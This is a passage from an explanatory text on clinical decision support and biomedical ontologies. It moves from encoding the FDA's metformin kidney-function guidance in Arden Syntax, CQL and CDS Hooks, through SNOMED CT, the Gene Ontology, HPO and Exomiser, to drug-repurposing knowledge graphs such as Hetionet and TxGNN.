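The last row shows a flaw. An old result of 22 is a good reason for caution, and a better rule would display it with its date. But without any time limit, the engine would also accept a reassuring result from six years ago and give no warning.

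### Missing and old results

The three-month limit in the example is arbitrary. The FDA calls for an eGFR before treatment and at least once a year afterwards, but that schedule doesn't settle how old a result a prescriber can rely on. A year-old result may be fine for a healthy outpatient but useless for an inpatient whose kidneys are failing this week. Geneva University Hospitals built a set of 20 medication rules, and a worked example in *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck* (Skalafouris, Reny and colleagues, 2022) searches for kidney results less than 30 days old. Studies of past prescribing can use older results. *Changing use of antidiabetic drugs in the UK* accepts results up to 540 days old, while *Prescription trend and lactic acidosis in patients prescribed metformin*, a Japanese study, classes kidney function as "unknown" after 180 days.

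Two of HL7's sample rules handle missing results in opposite ways. Both concern gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The first checks the dose against the patient's weight and a recent level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. If there is no creatinine result from the past week, the calculation has no answer, so the condition is not met and the physician sees no message, just as when the dose is acceptable. The second rule runs every five days during treatment and suggests a test if it finds no creatinine result from the past three days.

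HL7 warns that nobody has tested these samples or used them in care. The warning is needed because the dosing formula leaves out the patient's weight at one point. For a 70 kg patient with a kidney clearance of 20, the message would recommend 0.75 mg of gentamicin a day, when the intended dose was evidently 0.75 mg per kilogram, or about 50 mg. Anyone who reads the rule can find the mistake, but it could go unnoticed if nobody checks.

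### One guideline, several triggers

A check at the time of ordering covers only part of the FDA's advice. A patient already on metformin should stop if the eGFR later falls below 30, but no one places a new order at that point, so a second rule must run whenever the laboratory files a result. The yearly test needs a rule triggered by the passage of time. Some patients also have to stop metformin for a scan that uses an iodine-based dye, so another rule must run when the scan is ordered. *Application of digital and intelligent intervention in medication errors of metformin* describes a hospital alert triggered by such scan orders. It checks whether the patient takes metformin but leaves the physician to look up the kidney function.

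Hospitals can also run their rules on a schedule. *Clinical decision support system supported interventions in hospitalized older patients* reports that Zuyderland Medical Centre in the Netherlands checks every inpatient's drugs and laboratory values once a day. This catches drugs that became unsuitable for a patient after being prescribed, though up to a day late.

### Arden Syntax and the curly braces problem

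Arden Syntax became a standard in 1992. Its unit is the *medical logic module*, a file with enough knowledge for a single decision, such as the one in the metformin example. Each module also records its author, date, purpose and sources, so a hospital can see where a rule came from.

The hope was that hospitals would share modules, but the main obstacle is the text inside the curly braces, which refers to data in the local record system. Medexter, a company that sells Arden software, explains in its teaching slides that this text is not part of Arden Syntax. Each hospital has to replace it with a query that its own database can run. In HL7's samples, one set of braces refers to an allergy in nearly plain English, while another retrieves a calcium result with the codes 06210519 and 06210669, which would mean nothing in a hospital with a different laboratory system. A hospital can therefore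 copy a module's logic quickly, but somebody has to find the right data field for every item and check its units.

Medexter's *Arden Syntax is part of a comparison of CDS standards* acknowledges that hospitals have not widely adopted the language and gives this problem as the reason. Hospitals that did use it had to adapt what they bought. Denver Health, for example, modified commercial Arden modules for local needs, according to *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior*. Sharing can fail even within one organisation. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* describes a health system whose outpatient record held 2,300 medication rules, which its other systems could use only if staff copied them by hand.

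The usual remedy is to agree on shared definitions of the data first. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* uses a rule language in which rules refer to such definitions, and each hospital maps its database to them once. Arden Syntax has moved in the same direction. According to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *HL7 Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems, Edition 3.0*, the main change in version 3.0 is support for FHIR, HL7's common format for exchanging health data. Shared definitions make the mapping reusable, but rules still can't use an eGFR that exists only in a scanned letter.

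### Clinical Quality Language and CDS Hooks

Clinical Quality Language (CQL), also from HL7, is a newer language for writing the logic of a rule. Rule writers usually refer to patient data in a shared format such as FHIR and keep the lists of relevant codes separate, so a pharmacist can add a new metformin product without changing the logic. The same definition can be used in an alert and in a report that counts patients with an eGFR below 30 who are still taking the drug. *Phenotype execution and modeling architecture to support disease surveillance* reports that an English disease-surveillance network plans to move its definitions to CQL from OWL, an ontology language in which the network found clinical logic harder to express.

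CDS Hooks deals with a different problem, which is how a record system gets advice from software outside it. A *hook* is a point in a clinician's work at which the record system calls an outside service. With the hook in HL7's *Order Sign*, a metformin check would go like this:

1. A physician is about to sign the order, which is still a draft.
2. The record system sends the service the draft order and the patient's identifier, usually with data that the service has requested in advance, such as the latest eGFR.
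3. The service applies its rule.
4. It returns a *card* with a summary of under 140 characters and a level of urgency (information, warning or critical). The card can also include a button that removes the order, and a list of reasons for overriding the advice.
5. The record system decides how to display the card, and can report back whether the physician accepted it.

According to HL7's *CDS Hooks*, all this should take about half a second, since the physician is waiting. The specification also separates two kinds of missing data. If the record system searched for an eGFR and found none, it sends an empty result. If it could not or did not search, it leaves the item out, and the service must fetch the data itself or return an error. A service that confused the two could report that a patient had never had a kidney test when the network had failed.

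With this arrangement, one team can maintain a rule for many hospitals. HL7 has published designs that use it for drug interactions (*CDS Service Specification*) and for insurers' coverage requirements (*Supported Hooks*). CDS Hooks does not prescribe how a service reaches its advice, so a card could come from CQL rules or a machine learning model. It also does not specify what happens when several services return overlapping cards for the same order.

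### Guidelines as plans

An Arden module covers one decision, but many guidelines describe weeks or years of care. From the late 1990s, researchers developed languages for whole guidelines, including PROforma and Asbru. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* calls the results "Task Network Models", which are sets of decisions and actions that clinicians carry out in sequence or in parallel over time. In 2003, Peleg and colleagues compared six such languages, all of which can represent a guideline as this kind of plan.

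PROforma builds plans from three simpler kinds of task: enquiries, which obtain information, decisions and actions. A decision has a list of options, with arguments for and against each. The FDA's advice on metformin and scans would come out roughly as follows (this is an outline, not PROforma code):

```
PLAN      metformin and a contrast scan
ENQUIRY   What is the latest eGFR?
DECISION  Stop metformin?
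          for: eGFR between 30 and 60
          for: history of liver disease, alcoholism
               or heart failure
          for: dye goes into an artery
ACTION    Stop metformin at or before the scan
ENQUIRY   What is the eGFR 48 hours after the scan?
DECISION  Restart metformin?
          for: kidney function is stable
```

The software tracks where each patient is in the plan. It does not reach the last decision until the second eGFR arrives. If the answer to the first decision is no, it skips the steps that follow from stopping the drug.

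Asbru represents timing in particular detail. An author can give each step an earliest and latest start, an earliest and latest finish, and a minimum and maximum duration, all measured from a reference point such as the scan. The author can also set conditions for suspending or abandoning a plan. For the second kidney test, the earliest start is 48 hours after the scan, but the FDA gives no latest start. If the programmer leaves it blank, the software cannot flag the test as overdue, and a patient could go without metformin for weeks. If the programmer enters 72 hours, the programmer has set a clinical rule for the hospital.

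### What the prose leaves open

The FDA's text is more precise than many guidelines, but it still has several gaps of this kind. Patients can restart metformin if their kidney function is "stable", but the text doesn't define how large a change counts as unstable. Older patients need testing "more frequently" than once a year, with no interval specified. If the eGFR falls below 45 during treatment, the physician should weigh the benefits and risks, which is sensible advice but not something a computer can calculate. Some of this vagueness is probably deliberate, because it leaves room for judgement. A programmer can display the facts and leave the decision to the physician, but someone still has to choose when to display them.

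The number 30 isn't safe either. Geneva's metformin rule triggers at 30 *or below*, and it uses creatinine clearance from the older Cockcroft–Gault formula instead of eGFR. Take a slim 82-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL:

$$\frac{(140 - 82) \times 50}{72 \times 1.2} \times 0.85 \approx 29$$

Geneva's rule would produce an alert, but a rule that followed the FDA's limit of 30 would not, because the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, a common way to calculate eGFR, gives about 45 for the same blood sample. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) report in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* that primary care practices in Boston used a clearance of 50 as their threshold for metformin between 2009 and 2011, before the FDA's revision. The tool in *Development of a novel clinical decision support tool for diabetes prevention*,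 from 2022, still excluded patients by creatinine alone, the measure that the FDA had replaced six years earlier.

Outsiders can rarely see these choices. Aksu, Gashi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Effectiveness of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* that most papers on decision support do not analyse how the guideline was turned into software, and that standard methods for the conversion are rare. A formal version of the guideline at least makes the choices explicit to anyone with access to it, and software can check it for contradictions.

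### The forms in use

Most decision support still runs on rules that experts wrote. In *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, Bosetti, Grant and Catho (2025) report that this is true of the antibiotic tools in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the US Veterans Health Administration and the record systems of Epic, a large American supplier. They describe machine learning systems for this purpose as mostly experimental. In their 2020 overview, Sutton and colleagues report that about 40% of US hospitals had advanced decision support in 2017, but they do not separate rules from other methods.

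Drug checks are probably the most familiar kind of rule. A Dutch university hospital described in *Physicians' acceptance of pharmacists' interventions in daily hospital practice* has pop-ups for overdoses, duplicate drugs, allergies and interactions, based on a national drug database. The hospital turns off those that are irrelevant in practice. The Boston practices' system produced 197,288 medication alerts for 1,718 prescribers in three years, but only 4,120, about 2%, concerned kidney function.

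Dosing support can work without a warning. When a patient's kidney function was low, the Boston system changed the default dose and the other doses offered, and displayed a link to alternative drugs. Reminders appear when something has not been done. The system in *Development of a clinical decision support system for diabetes care* flags overdue tests. eGFR is due every year. HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, is due every three months if the last value was above 7% and every six months otherwise.

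Some hospitals send alerts to pharmacists first, partly to spare physicians from alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings when there are too many. *Development and implementation of “Check of Medication Appropriateness” (CMA)* reports that pharmacists in Leuven checked 39,481 alerts over 18 months. They sent physicians 2,568 electronic notes and made 637 phone calls, so they did not pass most of the alerts on to physicians.

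Order sets involve very little inference. They are prepared lists of the tests, drugs and nursing instructions for a common situation, such as admission with pneumonia, and the physician accepts or edits each item. The expertise is in which items are listed and which are ticked by default.

Telephone triage is the form closest to a MYCIN consultation. In England, the NHS 111 helpline and some ambulance services use a system called NHS Pathways. Most 111 call handlers are not clinicians. They read questions from the screen, starting with those that would reveal an emergency, and each answer determines what comes next. The call ends with a recommendation of what care is needed and how soon, such as an ambulance now, a family doctor within hours, or advice on managing at home.

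## How do ontologies let a computer reason about diseases and genes?

An ontology contains "is a" links, which allow a rule about asthma to cover every kind of asthma. A plain list of codes lets two hospitals record the same disease in the same way, but it lacks these links. In some ontologies, software infers many of the links from definitions. Geneticists also use ontologies to measure how similar two diseases or two patients are.

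### Definitions in SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT had over 378,000 concepts in December 2025 and is used in more than 80 countries (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026, *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*). A concept can belong in several places (pneumococcal pneumonia is both a lung disease and a bacterial infection), so classifying every concept by hand would leave many gaps. For many concepts, SNOMED CT's editors instead write a definition, and a *reasoner*, an inference engine for ontologies, derives the "is a" links from it.

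The definitions consist of attributes. *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* gives the examples of *finding site*, which links a disorder to a part of the body, and *causative agent*, which links it to a pathogen. In simplified form:

```
Bacterial lung infection = infection
                           AND finding site: SOME lung structure
                           AND causative agent: SOME bacterium

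Pneumococcal pneumonia   = infection
                           AND finding site: SOME lung structure
                           AND causative agent: SOME Streptococcus pneumoniae

Streptococcus pneumoniae   is a   bacterium
```

The reasoner checks whether everything that fits the second definition must also fit the first. Both describe infections of the lung, and *Streptococcus pneumoniae* is a bacterium, so the condition about the cause also holds. The reasoner then adds a link that no one entered by hand, "pneumococcal pneumonia is a bacterial lung infection". If editors later rearrange part of the anatomy, the reasoner also moves the disorders and procedures that depend on that part. *What is the abdomen?* describes how editors can use this to check whether a change makes sense.

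SNOMED CT calls a concept *primitive* if it has only a partial definition. The reasoner can place a primitive concept under others, but it can't recognise other concepts as cases of it, because the definition doesn't specify what is enough to qualify.

### Why the logic is so simple

SNOMED CT's logic, called EL, builds definitions mainly from "and" and "some". *Formal representation of complex SNOMED CT expressions*, for example, defines a leg fracture as anything that is both a bone fracture and a leg injury. According to *Analysing Syntactic Regularities and Irregularities in SNOMED-CT*, a simple logic was chosen because it guarantees efficient computation. Each statement has definite consequences, and the reasoner adds them until nothing new follows. Allowing "or" would force the reasoner to explore alternatives, which multiply quickly.

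*Dione*, an ontology of American diagnosis codes built partly from SNOMED CT, has 391,669 classes. ELK, a reasoner made for the simple logic EL, sorted them in 46 minutes on a desktop computer. Four other reasoners ran out of memory, and two had not finished after 48 hours. One of these six, CEL, was also made for EL, so a simple logic is not enough without efficient software.

The drawback is that authors cannot use "or", "not", "only" or "at least three" in a definition. They can create a concept called "seizure without fever", but the reasoner cannot use the "without". It also cannot work out that "no known allergy" contradicts a penicillin allergy in the same record, so a separate rule has to check for that.

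### Errors in the definitions

A reasoner can reach a wrong conclusion through valid logic if a definition is too broad. *Using description logics to evaluate the consistency of drug-class membership relations* illustrates inference by defining an antiseptic as something that treats or prevents bacterial infection. Penicillin does this, so the reasoner classifies it as an antiseptic. But doctors normally use the word for substances applied to skin and other surfaces, so the definition would need another condition to exclude penicillin.

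Missing details cause the opposite error. Lee audited 58 concepts for CT scans in SNOMED CT's Canadian edition and found possible faults in 38. One concept, a scan of the chest, abdomen, pelvis and neck with contrast dye, is listed under the general scan of the abdomen, pelvis and spine instead of the version with contrast. A metformin rule that covered the contrast version and all its subtypes would miss this scan. The audit was small, relied on one person's judgement, and covered only Canadian additions, so the error rate for SNOMED CT as a whole may be quite different.

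By December 2025, the editors of SNOMED CT's international edition had withdrawn 38,888 concepts as duplicates, 32,800 as ambiguous and 2,545 as erroneous. Researchers also write programs to find faults. Abeysinghe, Zheng and colleagues searched for missing links in SNOMED CT and in the NCI Thesaurus, a cancer vocabulary, in *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations* (2024).

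### The Gene Ontology and enrichment tests

Many experiments in biology end with a list of genes, such as those that are unusually active in a tumour. The Gene Ontology helps biologists find what these genes have in common. Its terms describe what a gene's product (usually a protein) does, where in the cell it acts, and which larger process it contributes to, such as DNA replication. In *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) count 39,906 terms.

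An *annotation* is a statement that links a gene to a term. Curators choose the most specific term that fits, and the annotation then also applies to all the more general terms above it, which *Exact score distribution computation for ontological similarity searches* calls the annotation-propagation rule. Genes for different steps of DNA repair therefore all count as DNA repair genes, even if no two share a specific term.

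Suppose that 200 of 20,000 genes carry the label "DNA repair", and that an experiment produces a list of 100 genes. By chance, the list should contain 100 × 200/20,000 = 1 of them. It contains eight. The *hypergeometric* formula gives the probability that a random list of 100 would contain eight or more:

$$P(X \geq 8) = \sum_{k=8}^{100} \frac{\binom{200}{k}\binom{19{,}800}{100-k}}{\binom{20{,}000}{100}} \approx 0.0000074$$

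The top of the fraction counts the ways to pick $k$ genes with the label and $100-k$ without it, and the bottom counts all possible lists of 100. The resulting probability is about 1 in 136,000, so DNA repair looks like a real theme of the experiment.

Biologists usually test every label at once, so such a small probability for DNA repair is less convincing than it would be if that were the only label tested. With 39,906 tests and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could make nearly 2,000 labels look significant. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, multiplies each probability by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.29, which is too high to be convincing, though nine genes would have given 0.03, which is below the threshold.

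In practice a program tests fewer labels, because many apply to few or no human genes. Eight genes would pass with up to about 6,800 tests. Bonferroni's correction is also stricter than necessary when labels overlap, and many researchers prefer a milder one that limits the expected share of false findings. Overlap also makes results repetitive, because a list rich in DNA repair genes will score highly for a dozen similar terms. Aleksander and colleagues report that this repetition is among users' most common complaints. It is part of the reason the editors removed 4,173 terms in three years and added only 768.

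### Well-studied genes

The calculation also assumes that curators have labelled all genes equally well, but the labelling is very uneven. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* found over 1,000 terms for the much-studied gene *transforming growth factor beta 1*, two for *chromosome 6 open reading frame 62*, and none for 611 other protein-coding genes. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* found that this imbalance has been consistently high over the years.

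This can invalidate an enrichment test. If the method behind the list could detect only 5,000 well-studied genes, and 150 of these carried the DNA repair label, an average of three would appear on the list by chance, and the probability of eight or more would be about 1%. A test against all 20,000 genes would still give a probability of 1 in 136,000.

Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, argue that researchers also choose richly annotated genes for their next experiments over genes with stronger molecular data, which would give the same genes still more annotations. Coverage also differs between species. Expert-reviewed annotations cover 84% of human protein-coding genes, but on average only 43% of those in plants and 35% in archaea, a group of single-celled organisms.

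*Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* showed that the same list of genes can give different results from one year to the next, because the ontology's terms and annotations keep changing. Aleksander and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which release they used.

### The Human Phenotype Ontology and information content

A *phenotype* is the set of a patient's observable features, such as signs, symptoms and test findings. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) dates from 2008 and provides about 17,000 standard terms for these features, according to *Generative Models and Sentence Transformers for the Recognition and Normalization*. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* (Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the HPO's curators have also recorded the features of more than 8,100 rare diseases. Software can therefore compare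 a patient's features with those of each disease.

Counting shared features would work badly, because some reveal far more than others. Most programs weight each feature by its *information content*. *A new method to measure the semantic similarity from query phenotypic abnormalities* gives the formula:

$$IC(t) = -\log \frac{N_t}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of diseases, and $N_t$ is the number that have the feature $t$ or a more specific form of it. Take 8,000 diseases, and say that 2,000 of them cause intellectual disability while only 8 abolish the retina's electrical response to light (the numbers are invented). With natural logarithms:

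| Feature | Diseases | Information content |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual disability | 2,000 of 8,000 | −ln(0.25) = 1.39 |
| No retinal response | 8 of 8,000 | −ln(0.001) = 6.91 |

Suppose a patient has both features. Disease A causes only the intellectual disability, and disease B causes only the loss of retinal response. Each disease matches one of the two features, but B ranks higher because its average score is 3.45, compared with 0.69 for A. INTERNIST-1's evoking strengths served a similar purpose, but an expert had to judge each one. Information content is calculated by counting, so errors in the records make it inaccurate. If curators have often failed to record a common feature, it looks rare and gets too much weight.

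When two features match only partially, the program uses the information content of the most specific term that covers both. In *Clinical phenotype-based gene prioritization* (Masino, Dechene and colleagues, 2014), that term for "intellectual disability" and "specific learning disability" is "cognitive impairment". The study counted genes instead of diseases, and 235 of its 2,488 genes had this term or a more specific one, which gives the match a score of 2.36.

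Masino and colleagues simulated patients who each had one of 33 genetic diseases and ranked all 2,488 genes for each patient. When the terms described the patient's features accurately, the right gene ranked first in 92% of cases. Adding irrelevant terms, half as many as the patient already had, lowered this only to 81%, but replacing the terms with vaguer ones lowered it to 20%. A vague term such as "abnormality of the eye" matches so many diseases that it barely helps the program rank the genes.

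The HPO sometimes lacks specific terms. Specialists in inherited immune disorders called this a major barrier to using it, and a European collaboration has since added over 60 terms. Behaviour is harder to standardise because descriptions of it are subjective and depend on context. The HPO team held two workshops on behaviour in 2023.

### How Exomiser ranks genes and diseases

Doctors often look for the cause of a rare disease by sequencing a patient's *exome*, the part of the DNA that codes for proteins. This yields tens of thousands of *variants*, places where the patient's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Picking out the harmful ones is not enough, since everyone carries about 100 variants that really do disable a copy of a gene, according to *Disease insights through cross-species phenotype comparisons*. Exomiser, a free program released in 2014, also considers the patient's phenotype.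 Cipriani, Pontikos and colleagues (2020), in *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization*, describe how version 12 works:

1. The user supplies the patient's variants and HPO terms.
2. Exomiser removes unreliable readings, variants that are too common to cause a rare disease, and variants that do not fit the expected pattern of inheritance. In 134 patients with inherited eye disease, this left an average of 474 variants in 358 genes.
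3. It gives each variant a score from 0 to 1 by multiplying its rarity by its predicted harm. The rarity score is 1 for a variant absent from the reference databases, about 0.77 for one with a frequency of 1%, and 0 above 2%.
4. It gives each gene a phenotype score by comparing the patient with human diseases that the gene causes, with mice and zebrafish in which it is altered, and with the same kinds of evidence for genes whose proteins interact with its own. The best match counts. If a matching human disease has the wrong pattern of inheritance, the score is halved.
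5. A statistical model, trained on 10,000 disease-causing and 10,000 harmless variants, combines the two scores, and Exomiser ranks the genes.

Exomiser is therefore a hybrid that matches phenotypes using knowledge curators wrote down and takes its final weighting from data. It can also rank diseases from HPO terms alone.

One of the 134 patients had Usher syndrome type II, an inherited loss of hearing and sight, and carried two different faults in the gene *USH2A*. Exomiser scored these at 1.0 and 0.849, an average of 0.924. Its phenotype comparisons came out as follows:

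| Compared with | Phenotype score |
|---|---|
| Usher syndrome type 2A in humans | 0.780 |
| Evidence for *PDZD7*, an interacting gene | 0.538 |
| Mouse with altered *USH2A* | 0.496 |
| Zebrafish with altered *USH2A* | 0.346 |

The best match, 0.780, combined with the variant score to give 0.965, and *USH2A* came first.

Across all 134 patients, the right variants came first in 74% of cases and in the top five in 94%. Without the HPO terms, the figures were 3% and 27%. This was a fairly easy test, because every patient already had a genetic diagnosis and nearly all the best matches were with human diseases already in the databases. The benefit of HPO terms depends on the tool and the patients. *Integration of Machine Learning-Based Pathogenicity Prediction and Phenotype Matching Improves Variant Prioritization* reports that a newer program, DiagAI, put the right variant first in 74% of 196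 cases when given HPO terms and in 42% without them.

Two of Exomiser's failures came from its source data. The gene *DHX38* ranked only seventh for one patient because the database did not yet include the eye disease that the gene causes. *COL9A3* ranked 39th for another patient, whose form of the matching disease requires two faulty copies of the gene. Orphanet, a catalogue of genetic diseases, included this form, but another catalogue, OMIM, listed the disease as requiring one faulty copy. Exomiser checked only OMIM, so it halved the gene's score.

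### Exomiser in national genome programmes

The 100,000 Genomes Project sequenced the genomes of about 100,000 people in the UK with rare diseases or cancer. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) compared Exomiser with language models in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*. They report that Exomiser put the right gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 cases with a genetic diagnosis. The UK's Genomic Medicine Service also uses Exomiser.

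Exomiser's results are more modest in patients without a diagnosis. *A Novel Approach to Interrogating Whole Genome Sequencing Data* (Sonner, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) followed the project's 440 rare-disease patients in Northern Ireland. Staff first searched *panels*, lists of genes with a well-established link to a type of condition, and diagnosed 62 patients. They then reviewed Exomiser's top five variants for everyone else and diagnosed another 27. For 23 of these 27, the gene was not an approved part of the panel when staff first searched it. Exomiser added diagnoses for a similar share of patients in the English pilot (6.1%) and a smaller share in Scotland (4.1%).

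Sonner and colleagues calculate that Exomiser's top five included the right variant for 80 of the 89 patients diagnosed, compared with 62 for the panels. The comparison favours Exomiser because only patients whom the panels had failed to diagnose went on to the second stage. New evidence about genes also had time to appear, since a median of 3.8 years passed between the first negative report and the later diagnosis. Staff still had to collect further evidence on each variant by hand, which was slow.

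More recent projects still rely on Exomiser. *Blood-based RNA-Seq of 5412 individuals with rare disease identifies new candidate diagnoses* combined it with measurements of gene activity and found 39 new candidate diagnoses in Britain's National Genomic Research Library. In the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network, *Phenotype-first patient matching with SimPheny identifies diagnostic candidates beyond curated gene associations* used Exomiser to list genes and then compared patients with one another, which can help when no database links the gene to a disease.

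### Conflicting disease names and Mondo

OMIM and Orphanet are two of dozens of disease vocabularies. To combine them, programs need *mappings*, which record that an entry in one corresponds to an entry in another. Matching entries by name is risky because the same name can refer to different diseases. Vasilevsky, Toro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mondo* that "Hoffman syndrome" is an exact synonym for a muscle and thyroid disorder in Orphanet and for an immune deficiency with limb malformations in OMIM. Another vocabulary mapped skin melanoma to two entries for an inherited *susceptibility* to melanoma, so a program could confuse people at risk of the cancer with people who have it.

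Small inaccuracies in the mappings between vocabularies also add up. Vasilevsky and colleagues followed mappings from one vocabulary to the next and got from adult Refsum disease to Zellweger syndrome, a different disorder. Their remedy is Mondo, an ontology that merges about 100,000 entries from 21 sources into more than 25,000 diseases and marks whether each synonym is exact, broader, narrower or merely related. As of October 2025, the companies Epic and IMO Health were introducing some of Mondo's rare-disease codes into health records. Every Cure, which searches for new uses for existing drugs, names Mondo in its *Attribution* as the backbone of its disease list.

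### Who keeps the ontologies up to date?

All this takes a lot of expert labour. In three years, the Gene Ontology's curators added findings from about 15,000 papers. When they replaced a group of terms about histones, the proteins that package DNA, they had to review over 2,000 annotations by hand. The HPO has been translated into ten languages, but volunteers and institutions updated only five of the translations in 2023. If the English name of a term changes, its translation loses its official status until someone checks it again.

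AI does little of this work so far. In one test, a language model wrote plausible definitions for new terms, but some were subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed the errors. Aleksander and colleagues are now evaluating an AI agent that researches and drafts terms, with separate software to check its changes. They do not yet accept gene functions that machine learning models predict from DNA or protein sequences, because the predictions are not precise enough.

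The work also needs steady funding. Both the HPO and Mondo come from the Monarch Initiative, an international consortium that, according to Cipriani and colleagues, the US National Institutes of Health supports. Britain's genome service therefore depends partly on knowledge that American research money helps maintain. If the money stopped, the existing files would still work, but they would lack newly discovered disease genes, as they once lacked *DHX38*.

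## Have knowledge graphs led to new treatments or discoveries?

Researchers search knowledge graphs for new uses of existing drugs, and ontologies such as Mondo and the Gene Ontology supply the terms for these graphs. The best-known result is baricitinib, an arthritis drug that scientists at a London company proposed for COVID-19 in February 2020 and that later reduced deaths in large trials. It is less clear how much the graph contributed to this discovery. The idea behind such searches goes back to a researcher who combined findings from separate sets of medical articles before these graphs existed.

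### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold because small arteries close. As *EpiphaNet* recounts, he found a few reports that these patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched articles that did not mention Raynaud's and learned that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.

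*Literature-based discovery* combines links reported in separate sets of articles. If one set links A to B and another links B to C, then A may be related to C. A researcher can start from A alone and look for a promising C ("open" discovery), or start from a suspected link between A and C and look for a B that connects them ("closed" discovery).

The result is only a guess, even if both sets of articles are right, because thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without contributing to it. In that case, thinning the blood would not help. The amoxicillin warning, by contrast, followed strictly from the rule and the record.

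*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from 31 to 47 minutes. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease. The researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the 11 such patients on fish oil, compared with one of the nine on olive oil.

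*Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) cited an early report of this trial as support for Swanson's method. But *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) found no significant benefit from the nutritional supplements it reviewed, which included fatty acids in three trials. Most of the trials in that review were of poor quality, so fish oil remains unproven, but the review is only weak evidence against it.

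Swanson also relied heavily on his own judgement. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* used a program to rank everything that shared connections with Raynaud's, and fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine in the same way, came 166th on the migraine list. A program can easily find chains of connections, but it also needs a way to tell the promising ones from thousands of others.

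### Hetionet and the problem of popular genes

A knowledge graph turns Swanson's chain into a *path*, a series of links from one node to another. In *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing*, Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues (2017) built a knowledge graph called Hetionet from 29 public sources. It has 47,031 nodes and about 2.25 million links. The nodes include 1,552 drugs and 137 diseases, along with genes, symptoms and side effects. One simple type of path runs from a drug to a gene whose protein the drug binds, then to a disease associated with that gene.

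Some genes have so many links that they connect almost any drug to almost any disease. Hetionet's method therefore gives less weight to paths through heavily connected nodes. For a path from drug to gene to disease, the weight is

$$(d_1 \times d_2 \times d_3 \times d_4)^{-0.4}$$

where $d_1$ is the number of genes the drug binds, $d_2$ the number of drugs that bind the gene, $d_3$ the number of diseases associated with the gene, and $d_4$ the number of genes associated with the disease. Say that the drug binds five genes and the disease has 50 (all the numbers here are invented). If ten drugs bind the gene and it has links to four diseases, the path weighs 10,000$^{-0.4}$, or 0.025. If 200 drugs bind it and it has links to 20 diseases, the weight falls to 0.004. The program adds up the weights of all paths of the same type between a drug and a disease. Information content does a similar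 job for phenotypes.

The steps so far are explicit, but a statistical model learns how much each type of path should count. Himmelstein and colleagues trained it on 755 known treatments and 29,044 other drug–disease pairs, then used it to score all 209,168 possible pairs. The most informative paths ran through similar drugs, or drugs of the same class, that already treat the disease. A pharmacologist would reason in roughly the same way, but this approach works poorly for a disease that has no treatment. Paths based on the fashionable idea that a drug should reverse a disease's effects on gene activity were barely informative.

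Epilepsy was a good test because researchers already know how most approved drugs affect seizures. Of the model's 100 highest-ranked drugs, 77 suppress seizures, 15 provoke them and 8 have no established effect. Hetionet uses the same "binds" link for drugs that activate a protein and drugs that block it, so the model could often identify drugs relevant to seizures but not whether they suppress or provoke them.

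### TxGNN

TxGNN (Huang, Chandak and colleagues) is designed for diseases that have no treatment. It uses PrimeKG, a graph built from 20 sources. *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) describes the graph, which has 129,375 nodes and about 4.05 million links and covers 7,957 drugs and 17,080 diseases. PrimeKG also records contraindications, so a model can learn from harmful pairings as well as useful ones. The number of diseases depends partly on how finely the sources divide them. Chandak and colleagues note that the Mondo disease ontology lists 37 subtypes of autism, while clinicians have identified three.

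Huang, Chandak and colleagues, in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, report that 92% of these diseases have no approved use of a drug in the graph. TxGNN handles them as follows:

1. A neural network gives every node an embedding based on its own links and those of its neighbours.
2. For a disease with little information, the program finds diseases with similar connections and blends their embeddings into the disease's own.
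3. The model scores each drug for how likely it is to treat the disease, and separately for how likely it is to be unsuitable.
4. A second program, the Explainer, picks out the links that mattered most to the score and displays them as paths.

Most of the links that go into TxGNN are explicit and a person can check them, but the scores are learned. The Explainer's paths consist of written facts that a learned program selected. This selection seems to reflect what the model uses. The model performed almost as well with only the links that the Explainer rated as important, about 15% of the total, as it did with the whole graph, but it performed much worse with only the other 85%.

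This does not make a path good medical evidence. One of TxGNN's top five suggestions for a rare disorder of water retention was amyl nitrite, a drug that widens blood vessels. The path went from the disorder to the gene *AVPR2*, then to heart failure, then to the gene *NPR1*, which the drug acts on. All four links could be correct and the drug could still be useless. For Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the liver, TxGNN's best candidate was deferasirox, but the published support that Huang and colleagues cite is about the drug's ability to remove iron, not copper.

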